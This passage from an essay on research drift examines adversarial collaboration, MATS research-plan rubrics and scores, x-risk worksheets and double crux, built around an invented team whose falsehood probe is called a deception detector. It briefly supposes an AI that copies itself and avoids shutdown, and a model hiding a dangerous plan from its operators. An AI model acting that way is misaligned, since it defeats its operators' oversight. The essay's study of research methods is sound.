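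An earlier experiment with 281 groups on a similar task was less encouraging. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports that GPT-4o increased information sharing but had no significant effect on the groups' final decisions. Human facilitators had no significant effect on decisions either, so the model's age is not the only possible explanation.

A model might help most by supporting a person who already disagrees. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) used a model as devil's advocate in groups with unequal power. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought the extra effort was pointless if the outcome stayed the same. Appointed human advocates persuaded people less than sincere dissenters did, and models may have the same weakness.

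### Designing a self-review

Of the design choices, using outside readers has the best practical support, especially when the readers have time, pay and access to the data. Hiding authorship has experimental support, but only from tests with logic problems, and in people who also believed they held a different view. Researchers would soon recognize their own work, but two teams could exchange unsigned summaries, or a team could give its draft to several different models as a stranger's work.

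Delay has the weakest support of the three. Trouche and colleagues' participants became more critical within minutes, so they did not need a long wait. Some of the psychologists who lost confidence in their findings took many years to do so, but by then they had also learned better statistics and seen their field's standards change. Putting a draft aside for two weeks may help, but none of these studies separates the effect of time from the effects of other changes over the same period.

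None of the three has been tested on drift, and each could fail if the reader receives only the current description of the project. An alternative, also untested, is to ask an outsider what question the study answers, instead of asking anyone to find a fault. The invented team could send her its methods and results without the title, introduction or conclusions. If she writes "whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones", the team can compare her answer with its original question and see the difference.

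## Can adversarial collaboration show that a question has been swapped?

An outsider may be able to tell a team what its study measures, but she has little reason to care if the team set out to learn something else, whereas someone who disputes the team's conclusion does. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the test before they know the results. Unlike an appointed devil's advocate, the opponent believes the opposing view and helps plan the study instead of commenting on it.

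Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, recommend roughly this procedure:

1. Someone who wants to attack a published claim proposes joint research to the people who made it. If the dispute runs deep, the two sides ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
2. They agree on a first study. Each side states which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter records these statements.
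3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one further experiment.
4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
5. Otherwise they publish together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, within a length they have agreed beforehand.

Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new. In an erratum a few months later, they acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already used a similar one.

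### Agreeing on a test

Suppose the invented team invites a researcher who believes that its probe cannot detect deception. The team proposes to test the probe on a thousand new true and false statements. She also expects it to score about 96%, because she doesn't doubt that it recognises falsehood. Since both sides predict the same result, the test cannot show which of them is right. She asks instead for conversations in which a model misleads a customer using only true statements, where she expects the probe to fail.

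As in the earlier calculation about the 96%, a result is weak evidence when both claims predict it almost equally well. A team working alone can check for this, but it has to guess what a sceptic would predict, whereas an opponent can tell the team directly.

Negotiation can also reveal that people are using a word differently. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) point out that some scientific conflicts are illusory because the two sides use the same term for different things. A team that has come to use "deception" to mean "falsehood" would have to explain its definition to someone who does not share it.

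This is an argument about how the method should work. The evidence consists mainly of individual cases, and none was designed to detect research drift.

### The Linda problem

Mellers and colleagues tried to resolve a dispute about whether people had answered the wrong question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had asked participants to read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the error a conjunction effect and argued that people had judged resemblance instead of probability, much as Kahneman explained the Tom W. rankings.

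Kahneman and Tversky later found the same effect when they asked one group how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" and another how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of these people had made no error, because "and" can also be used to add groups together. For example, "We invited friends and colleagues" means that all the friends and all the colleagues were invited. If people read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way, they were counting all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, and should have given a larger number. The experiment would then have measured how people understand "and".

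Hertwig tried a clearer phrase on students in Munich. On average, they estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers. The figure was 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" but 125 for the clearer phrase, "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect had disappeared.

Kahneman agreed that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that this explained his results. He thought that "who are" strongly cued people to think of the overlap, so he too expected it to remove the effect, and testing that phrase could not distinguish between their explanations. Hertwig then suggested "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted this wording but predicted that the effect would persist, so their predictions now differed.

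Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, they also estimated how many were high school teachers. Hertwig proposed removing this item for the second experiment. For the third, Kahneman proposed adding five extra items and having participants rank all the items before estimating. An asterisk marks an estimate significantly higher than the one for bank tellers.

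| Description | One extra item | No extra items | Five extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| With "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| With "who are" | 34.6* | 23.1 | Not tested |

Kahneman's prediction for "and are" held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second, so each man's follow-up supported his prediction. None of the three researchers had expected the extra items to matter in this way.

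Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig changed sides. Kahneman thought the experiments with extra items had conclusively ruled out the ambiguity explanation, but admitted that the result of the other experiment had completely surprised him. He suggested that people think more analytically about a description when they see it alone. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less when people were comparing items, but thought it too early to say that it didn't matter at all.

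*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, the subject of a second story in the original experiments, and the Linda results did not support the ambiguity explanation.

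The collaboration did not settle the dispute, but the two sides replaced a phrase that fit both explanations with one that could distinguish between them. The invented team needs to make a similar change.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium applied the method to a much larger dispute, between two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, associates consciousness with the broadcast of information across large parts of the brain, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* explains. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory associates it with how far a system's parts form a unified whole. Supporters of each theory worked with researchers committed to neither. Before collecting data, they registered their design, their conflicting predictions and what each outcome would mean.

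The predictions concerned brain activity while someone looks at a picture. Supporters of integrated information theory expected areas towards the back of the cortex to stay active and synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture. Supporters of the workspace theory expected a brief burst of activity involving the front of the brain when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

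*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante et al., 2025) reports results from 256 people who viewed clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. Some areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as an image lasted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation that supporters of integrated information theory had predicted. Frontal areas carried some information about the images, but little about certain features, and generally showed no burst of activity when an image disappeared. The consortium's press release, *Rethinking Consciousness* (idw, 2025), describes the results as challenging core assumptions of both theories.

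Other researchers disputed whether the experiments had tested the core of integrated information theory. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* recounts how the debate turned acrimonious in 2023, after the consortium announced its first results. More than a hundred academics signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments tested predictions by particular theorists that did not follow from the theory's central ideas. The theory defines a mathematical quantity of integrated information, which nobody can calculate for a whole human brain, so the consortium measured activity and synchronisation instead.

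A defender of the workspace theory could similarly object that the missing burst may be weak evidence about consciousness if participants paid little attention to an image disappearing.

These critics allege that the consortium tested an easier question than the one people wanted answered. The consortium had announced its predictions in advance, so this was not drift, and the theories' supporters had agreed that the results would count. But the agreed tests had not resolved the objection, and people outside the collaboration, including many hostile to one of the theories, pressed it.

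### Two views of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a collaboration in April and May 2023 between people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events, and two domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI.

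For eight weeks, the participants debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public taking AI risk more seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

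The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which in this project meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and selected 33 for quick forecasts. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

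One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the initial gap was 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30.3 points if the answer was yes and shrink to 19.2 if it was no. Their combined estimate of the chance of a "yes" was 22%, so the expected gap was (0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2), or about 21.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5% of the gap. Most of it would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators found no such abilities.

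The weaker cruxes are more useful for understanding drift. One sceptic gave a 75% chance that an AI-controlled robot could assemble a complicated model car from instructions by 2030, but put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not this happened. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which are common topics in arguments about AI risk, were also weak cruxes. Someone who studied them to settle this dispute could do excellent work without bringing the two sides closer.

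A research team could use the same pair of conditional forecasts. The invented team might ask its opponent how likely the probe is to detect deception if it scores 96% on the statements, and if it scores 55%. If her two answers are nearly the same, she sees almost no connection between the result and the target problem, though she could be wrong. In the forecasting project, many judgements took only about ten minutes, and sceptics who began near zero had little room to lower their estimates.

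The collaboration also showed that much of the disagreement depended on how the organisers had framed the question. At a participant's suggestion, they asked about a wider range of severe outcomes over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave these a 30% chance and the median concerned participant 40%. The groups differed far more about extinction this century than about whether AI would eventually do great harm.

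Another set of opponents failed to find a near-term test of their disagreement. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Asterisk published in November, lists 11 points on which they agree.

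Both sides agreed that AI systems would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so high scores could not decide between their views. They disagreed about how much such scores reveal about real work. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the tests represented real work poorly, whereas *AI 2027* treated the gap between the two as smaller and considered some benchmarks important evidence about the automation of AI research.

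They did agree that the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, arrived and came into use within a decade. But they had not agreed on an experiment that could show this sooner, and said they were still working on suitable measures. Their statement is therefore useful preparation for an adversarial collaboration rather than a completed one.

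### Benefits and costs

Isch, Tetlock and Clark argue that adversarial collaboration can correct faults that other reforms leave in place. A team that registers its plan and shares its data can still choose a measure that does not capture what the team claims to study. An opponent who helps with the design can object to the measure before anyone collects the data.

Isch and colleagues questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most thought the resulting work was better than their other publications, and none thought it was worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Arbiters said that the teams, working alone, would have made different choices and reached confident but contradictory conclusions. This suggests that opponents challenge assumptions a team would otherwise leave alone.

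These accounts are favourable, but the sample was skewed towards successful projects. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had led to publication or was close to it. They did not measure research quality independently, and two of the three researchers had already promoted the method.

The scholars generally found these projects harder than ordinary ones and had long discussions about definitions and methods. Participants need the right temperament, a well-defined disagreement and a willing opponent. Someone who suspects that their theory would fail has a good reason to refuse. The invented team might have trouble finding an opponent because few outsiders would care enough about one probe to spend weeks arguing about it.

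Few participants reported a clear change of mind. About 34% said they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to end a scientific dispute, but researchers can correct drift without changing their minds. Hertwig and Kahneman kept their theories and still changed the wording of their experiment. The invented team could remain confident in its probe while agreeing to test it on deceptive conversations, which would satisfy the three-part test.

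### When opponents share the same drift

Opponents argue about the points they disagree on, so they can both miss a mistake they share. Hertwig and Kahneman both expected the phrase "who are" to remove the conjunction effect. It did not do so in the first experiment, and they learned this only because they had included the phrase anyway.

Suppose the invented team's opponent believes that the probe responds to how common a statement is in ordinary text, rather than to whether it is false. The two sides could design an excellent test using obscure truths and popular misconceptions, have an impartial arbiter run it, and produce a convincing winner. Neither side would know whether the probe detects deception, but readers might trust the work more because rivals had agreed on the method.

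Adversarial collaboration can even encourage problem substitution, because opponents need a test that both accept and can carry out, and such a test may be easiest to find for a simpler question than the one in dispute. The Cogitate Consortium chose predictions about measurable brain activity, and the Forecasting Research Institute looked mainly for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. Both announced these choices, but a small team and its opponent might make a similar choice in conversation and never record it.

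A team can lower this risk by inviting someone who disputes the relevance of its results, not just their accuracy. The arbiter could also keep a copy of the original question and, before approving a test, ask each side how each likely result would change its answer to that question. No study has tried this as a check for drift. In the popular misconceptions case, though, both sides would probably have to admit that their estimates for deception would hardly change. The arbiter could then ask them to design a test that includes some deception.

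## How do alignment programmes review a project's theory of change?

Few projects attract an opponent who will spend weeks on them. It is easier for a training programme or a funder to have researchers write down why their work should matter, and to ask someone outside the team to read the answer. Researchers usually write it as a theory of change, a chain of steps by which a project's output should reduce a named risk or solve a named problem. The chain runs from an activity to an output, then to somebody's use of that output, and finally to a lower risk. The invented team might write:

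1. Activity: we train a probe on statements labelled true or false.
2. Output: we have a probe that raises an alarm when a model deceives its user.
3. Use: a company runs the probe on its model's conversations and investigates every alarm.
4. Reduced risk: the company discovers that a model is deceptive before it does serious harm.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, though the last two follow fairly naturally from the second. To connect the first two, the team would have to add a step such as "a probe that recognises false statements also recognises deception". Once that step is written down, a colleague can dispute it or ask for a test. Without writing out the chain, the team could leave the assumption unstated for four months.

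Writing out the chain helps only if the steps are small and the words precise. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety gives a short theory of change for most research directions. One goes from breaking a model's activations into simple components to identifying deception, without explaining how anyone would recognise deception among the components. The entry on monitoring a model's written reasoning is more careful, because it includes the condition that the written reasoning must accurately reflect the model's actual reasoning. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the areas, so the research may cover steps that their summaries omit.

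The entry on lie detectors is the most relevant to the invented team. Arb Research notes that some of this work requires a lie to involve an intent to deceive, while the rest looks only for statements the model believes to be false. It then gives one theory of change for both: the detectors flag suspicious behaviour or help to check a model before release. The invented team could have used that same paragraph in its first-week plan and its fourth-month report.

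### The MATS research plan

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has published the form it uses. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) gives the instructions and marking scheme for people who took part that summer. They had to write about two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours, containing:

- a project description of up to 120 characters and an abstract of up to 1,000;
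- a threat model, which is an account of how advanced AI could plausibly cause harm, or a factor that makes such harm more likely;
- a theory of change, with the main ways the project might fail and the reason for choosing it;
- the research activities and outputs planned for the programme;
- possible later work if those activities succeed.

Graders mark the plan out of 100:

| Part | Points | What graders look for |
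|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | An explanation of the project's potential impact on the risk, its feasibility and how neglected the approach is |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable mechanism, stated assumptions, possible failures and dangers of misuse, and open, coherent reasoning |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific, measurable and achievable work with a timeline, which will yield enough information to judge whether the project succeeded |

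MATS says it wants participants to evaluate their projects critically without the exercise interfering with their research. It also modelled the plan on its idea of an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds such work, so that participants could reuse the text. In its review of the previous winter's programme, MATS similarly says that the plan should help people contribute to research strategy with a clear goal and make it easier for them to write a grant proposal afterwards.

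MATS seems to have achieved the second purpose. At the start of that winter programme, 69% of participants felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the fund to continue their projects, 30 received money. MATS partly credits the research plan and its accompanying workshops, although it had no comparison group.

MATS promised feedback on the plan only by the end of the summer programme, so a participant could receive the graders' comments after doing most of the work. MATS encouraged participants to show drafts to their mentor, peers and MATS staff before then. For a project that might be drifting, a colleague's question in the first weeks would be more useful than careful grading in the last week.

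### Scoring the invented project

Suppose that in its first plan the invented team promises to build a set of deceptive conversations and test its probe on them, but doesn't explain how. Four months later, it fills in the same form to describe the project it carried out. The table shows invented scores for both versions. The second version has two scores because the result depends on whether the grader notices that the project has changed.

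| Part | As planned | As finished, swap unnoticed | As finished, swap noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model (20) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Theory of change (40) | 32 | 32 | 18 |
| Activities and outputs (40) | 28 | 37 | 33 |
| **Total** | **76** | **85** | **67** |

The team can easily supply a threat model, because deceptive AI systems are just as dangerous whether or not the team studied them. A grader who checks for a clear account of the danger will find one.

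The team gains points for activities and outputs by changing its question. A grader would doubt that it could build convincing examples of deception in time, but a large collection of labelled statements, an accuracy target and a finished experiment are specific, measurable and achievable. Rewarding measurability can push people towards the easier question, as the specific goals in Murphyjitsu can. One item counts against the change, because the grader has to judge whether the results will show if the project succeeded. A careful grader would answer that 96% accuracy on statements cannot show whether a deception detector works, but the team could satisfy a less careful one by defining success as 95% accuracy.

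Most of the marks the project could lose are for its theory of change, where the grader has to decide whether the mechanism is reasonable and whether the team has stated its main assumptions. The grader may still miss the gap if the team calls its product a "deception probe" throughout. Asking for failure modes might not expose the gap either, because people doing a premortem may list only technical faults.

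Even when the grader notices, the total falls only from 76 to 67, because the grader adds up points, whereas a theory of change works only if every step does. Suppose three steps each have a 90% chance of holding if the steps before them hold, and a fourth has a 10% chance. The average is 70%, but the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. A programme that wanted to catch drift could ask graders to name the weakest step and report it separately from the total.

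The most promising question for this team, near the end of the rubric under the timeline, is what happens to the timeline if the planned activities are unsuccessful. In its first week, the team might have answered, "If we can't build deceptive conversations, we will use false statements." That answer would have recorded the substitution before it happened, and a grader could have asked what the team could conclude about deception from false statements.

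### Does the plan reward a good story?

MATS says it wants participants to learn to explain their research "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. That skill is useful to someone who needs a grant, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation is true. All 20 threat-model points depend on whether graders think the plan explains something. In the winter programme, ten former participants graded the plans. The median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other parts, and the median total was 76. MATS took this to show that most participants could formulate and present a research plan effectively, but the scores don't show how many of the theories of change were sound.

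The stakes also encourage participants to sound confident. Grades on their plans, mentors' endorsements and whether they had found outside funding helped MATS decide who could stay for an extension of several months. A participant who suspects that a proxy has little to do with the target problem therefore has a reason to play down this doubt or leave it out.

MATS partly offsets this by awarding points for stated assumptions and key uncertainties, and by telling participants that they may include unknowns and questions. A participant could therefore gain points for writing "we do not know whether detecting falsehood helps to detect deception". Because the plan is also a grant application, people outside the team may read it, including a grant manager with no stake in the probe. MATS also warned that anyone whose project changed significantly during the extension might have to contact the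 fund for advice. A team that did so would be declaring that its question had changed. But it would have to notice the change first, and MATS told participants that some deviation from the plan was acceptable.

### Changes after the review

Like an early premortem, a single review cannot reveal a change of research question that happens later. MATS collects its plans about halfway through the main programme, so they can reflect a few weeks of work. This resembles Dickinson's "midmortem" but lacks its main advantage for detecting drift, because MATS doesn't ask participants what question they started with. A team that has already moved from studying deception to studying falsehood can describe the new question as its proposed project and get a good mark for clarity.

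The basic arrangement has lasted. In 2025, MATS told applicants that they would write a research plan, including a threat model and a theory of change, to guide their work for the rest of the programme. Such a plan could protect a project from drift if somebody goes back to it. MATS's *Summer 2026*, the page for its latest programme (120 fellows and 100 mentors), still describes a research plan midway through as the tradition. In a post for applicants that January, MATS (2026) was less definite, saying that the first of two milestones had in the past been a project proposal or a research plan. The second is a poster presentation at a closing symposium.

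The symposium is in effect a second review. In the winter 2023–24 programme, audience members scored each talk out of 100, with 50 points for what the researchers did, 30 for why they did it and 20 for style. The average talk received 15 evaluations. But former participants had marked the written plans and a mixed audience marked the talks, so perhaps few people could compare a project's plan with its talk. Someone who had read the invented team's plan might have asked at the talk what happened to the deceptive conversations it promised.

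Later programmes have linked the two milestones more closely. MATS (2026) reports that several teams in the winter 2026 group gave symposium talks based on their mid-programme plans. MATS also now uses double-blind review of the milestones and the mentor's endorsement to decide who continues into an extension of 6 to 12 months. A reviewer who receives both milestones could check whether they address the same question, but MATS has not said that reviewers do this.

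Weekly meetings offer more chances to notice a change. MATS employs research managers, who meet most participants and mentors every week. When it piloted the role in autumn 2023, managers asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether the participant needed more computing power or had feedback for their mentor. The invented team could have answered all four questions positively every week, since its accuracy was rising. Some managers went beyond these questions. One participant in the following programme said their manager had encouraged them to think about their theory of change, and another valued having a space to question the direction of their work.

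Participants may also share doubts with a manager that they would keep from a mentor. MATS found that they were sometimes reluctant to tell mentors about problems because mentors help decide who stays. Reading out the original question at each meeting might protect this team from drift better than adding another page to the plan.

### What the scores predict

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the scores given to research plans, called SRPs or FRPs depending on the year, with later results. It covers three programmes and uses rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put people in exactly the same order and 0 means no consistent relationship. Each correlation is based on between 72 and 100 people.

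| Programme | Mentor ratings | Published anything | Number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | +0.23 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Eighth | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Ninth | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Participants with better plans got, at most, slightly better ratings from their mentors. By a simple approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the largest correlation runs from about 0 to 0.44, and the apparent decline from one programme to the next could easily be chance. MATS calls the correlations with publications modest but generally positive, but they are so close to zero that "absent" is a better description. Participants in the ninth programme had hardly had time to publish, since it ended in late March 2026 and MATS dates its wider analysis 10 May.

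These findings do not show that writing a plan is useless. MATS itself suggests that graders and mentors may be assessing different things, since a project's contribution to reducing risk is not the same as how well someone carries out research. The mentors' ratings are also imprecise. In the wider analysis, MATS (2026) found that mentors' scores on four qualities mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that they recorded a general impression. A more hopeful possible explanation for the weak link with publications is that low marks led people to repair their projects, which would make the early scores poor predictors of how those projects turned out.

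MATS concludes that the plan is worth keeping as a "forcing function" that makes participants think about things they might otherwise put off, but not as a measure of how well they did. That is a reasonable reading, although the correlations don't test it. To find out whether writing a plan improves participants' thinking, MATS would have to compare people who wrote one with similar people who did not.

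The other results are indirect. Participants in the winter 2023–24 programme rated their own theories of change 1.25 points higher out of 10 at the end than at the start. This was the smallest gain of the four abilities they rated, behind technical skill, breadth of knowledge and research taste. They also had ten weeks of mentoring, seminars and discussion groups, so the plan can explain only part of the gain. After the extension that followed, MATS reported that about three-quarters of participants had published their work in some form. When it asked how satisfied they were with their output compared with their initial goals, equal numbers said it was below, met or exceeded their expectations. Only 16 to 18 people answered each survey, and researchers may have been satisfied with work that answered a different question from the one they planned to study.

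Publication is an especially poor sign that a project has stayed on course, since a team can usually publish more by switching to an easier question. MATS noticed that participants in its winter programme seemed more inclined than an earlier group to concentrate on publishable projects rather than change direction repeatedly. This probably helped their careers, but it helped with the target problem only if the changes of direction they avoided would have been distractions rather than corrections.

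No published study seems to have compared the question in a research plan with the question the finished project answered. MATS would be well placed to do this, because it has several years of plans and can look up the resulting papers. Other programmes also ask for a theory of change in project proposals, but they don't seem to have published grades or outcomes.

### Worksheets and mandatory statements

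Researchers can also review a theory of change without belonging to a programme. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which MATS put on its 2024 reading list, Hendrycks and Mazeika offer an "x-risk sheet", a worksheet for analysing how a piece of research affects existential risk from AI. Researchers first state how they intend the work to reduce such risks, and which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes it directly affects. If the effect is indirect, they name the contributing factors it would change. They then describe a future scenario in which the research direction could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, if that does not apply, be highly beneficial in some other way.

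Describing a scenario makes people think about how somebody would use the result, which is the part of the chain that a paper about accuracy can most easily leave out. The invented team might write that a future model conceals a dangerous plan from its operators and the probe exposes it. This scenario depends on the probe flagging concealment, and a thoughtful team member might realise that nobody has tested whether it does. But the scenario only has to be possible, so the team could write the same two sentences before and after the swap.

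Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single response settles whether research is relevant to existential risk. They provide completed worksheets for five papers that, in their view, reduce such risks in different ways. These show a newcomer how to describe a successful chain from research to reduced risk, but none shows a failed chain, so an example of a respectable paper that doesn't connect with its stated risk would be useful. Nobody appears to have studied how researchers fill in the worksheet.

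A related requirement at the NeurIPS conference provides more evidence. In 2020, the organisers made every author submit a statement of the work's broader impact, a rule that covered more than 9,000 submissions, according to *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). An impact statement describes good and bad consequences for society, whereas a theory of change describes the steps towards a particular goal. In both cases, though, researchers have to explain in writing what their work might lead to, and somebody else decides whether the explanation is adequate.

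The organisers asked for "a balanced perspective" that included ethical aspects and future consequences. They gave authors little other help, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes, although they did include advice for theoretical work with no foreseeable effect on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that authors tended to discuss more positive than negative aspects, despite the request for balance. Many statements covered well-established topics such as privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, and some authors investigated possible ethical problems in depth.

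A theory of change would probably attract the same optimism, since its purpose is to describe a benefit. The familiar topics are also a warning, because an author who knows that reviewers expect a paragraph on privacy can write one without thinking much about the particular paper. The invented team could do the same with a standard paragraph about deceptive AI. MATS gives its participants much more guidance than NeurIPS did, including a detailed rubric, examples and, in winter 2023–24, a workshop. This may produce more specific answers, or just answers that match the rubric more closely. *AI Ethics Statements* fairly notes that the NeurIPS requirement was in its first year, with few examples to follow, and that its full potential remained unknown.

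In 2021, NeurIPS switched to a checklist and asked authors whether they had considered potential negative effects on society. A checklist takes less time, but it would be a poor way to find drift. The invented team would sincerely tick "yes" if asked whether it had considered the link between its result and its target problem. It could discover the missing step only by trying to write the link down.

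The statements had the clearest effect where reviewers could hold a paper back. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers they received, four were rejected and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The sample is small, and the advisers were looking for ethical problems, not a swapped question. But the conditions gave authors a specific task, which a score of 67 out of 100 does not. A programme could likewise approve the invented team's next stage of work on condition that the team either tests the probe on a small set of deceptive conversations or stops calling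 it a deception detector.

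## What do crux documents and builder–breaker exercises add?

A reviewer can impose a condition on the invented team only after noticing the weak step in its plan. The team could instead set its own conditions in its first week by writing a crux document. A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if it turned out to be false, and the document lists the project's cruxes and what would make the team give up each one. In a builder–breaker exercise, someone else looks for the weaknesses. One side proposes a solution, and the other describes a case in which it fails.

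### Finding a crux

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien uses school dress codes as an example. Suppose someone supports dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction and make differences in wealth less obvious. If good evidence showed that dress codes did neither, they might drop the view or find another reason for it. It is much easier to research whether dress codes affect how well pupils concentrate than whether schools should have them.

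The method therefore deliberately replaces a hard question with an easier one. This isn't drift, because the person has stated how the answer to the easier question would change their answer to the harder one.

Many reasons for a view aren't cruxes. Suppose the invented team is 70% confident that its probe detects deception. If the probe failed on new topics, the team might lower this only to 62%, because it could train on more topics. If the probe ignored true but misleading statements, the team might drop to 10%. If the team is also 80% sure that the probe would catch such statements, its confidence must rise to 85% if the probe does catch them, because (0.8 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.10) = 0.70. A successful test would raise its confidence by 15 percentage points, but a failure would lower it by 60. A team may never test a belief that it takes for granted, even though the project depends on it.

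Double crux is a version for two people who disagree. They look for a second statement on which they also disagree, and which could change either person's mind about the first. Sabien gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing specific test cases, preferably about what to do.
3. Look for double cruxes, either by comparing separate lists or by making claims together and saying what would refute them.
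4. Imagine the crux turning out each way, and check whether the conclusion would really follow.
5. Repeat, since one crux often depends on a deeper one.

The two people succeed when they accept the same if–then statements, even if they still disagree about the answer. An engineer on the invented team might want a company to monitor its model with the probe, while a colleague does not. They could agree that the company should use the probe if it catches a model misleading customers with true statements, and not otherwise. They would then know to test whether the probe catches this.

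The second step could also take them in the wrong direction, because a new batch of true and false statements is a very concrete test case. Defining terms gives some protection. Sabien retells a story about CIA analysts who agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, then found that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. Two people who both write "deception" may also mean different things by it.

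Sabien labels the chapter "Preliminary/tentative". Some of the ideas behind double crux are well understood, including a theorem about when ideal reasoners must agree and psychological research on defensiveness. But he writes that CFAR's extension of them to every kind of disagreement is based on informal theories, has had some preliminary success and "has yet to receive formal study". He gives no figures for that success, so his case for double crux relies on argument and teaching experience.

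A commenter on the chapter describes several people practising double crux who debated something like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, although none of them knew any medicine. They searched for a testable crux among their existing beliefs when they should have opened a textbook. Two engineers who know a lot about probes but little about deception could make the same mistake.

Writing a crux document alone is even harder, because nobody is there to disagree. CFAR taught a separate class on finding one's own cruxes to prepare people for double crux, but Sabien notes that nobody had written up the class when his chapter appeared.

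### Cruxes that researchers have published

Alignment researchers have published cruxes in several forms. Some documents list the beliefs behind a broad outlook. In one online debate, a participant who expected each generation of AI to help align the next said that two things would count against this view: values drifting further apart with each generation, and progress continuing to accelerate. The participant's beliefs about these could turn out to be false, but the participant did not say what to measure or when. The participant also thought the disagreement was too broad to reduce to five double cruxes.

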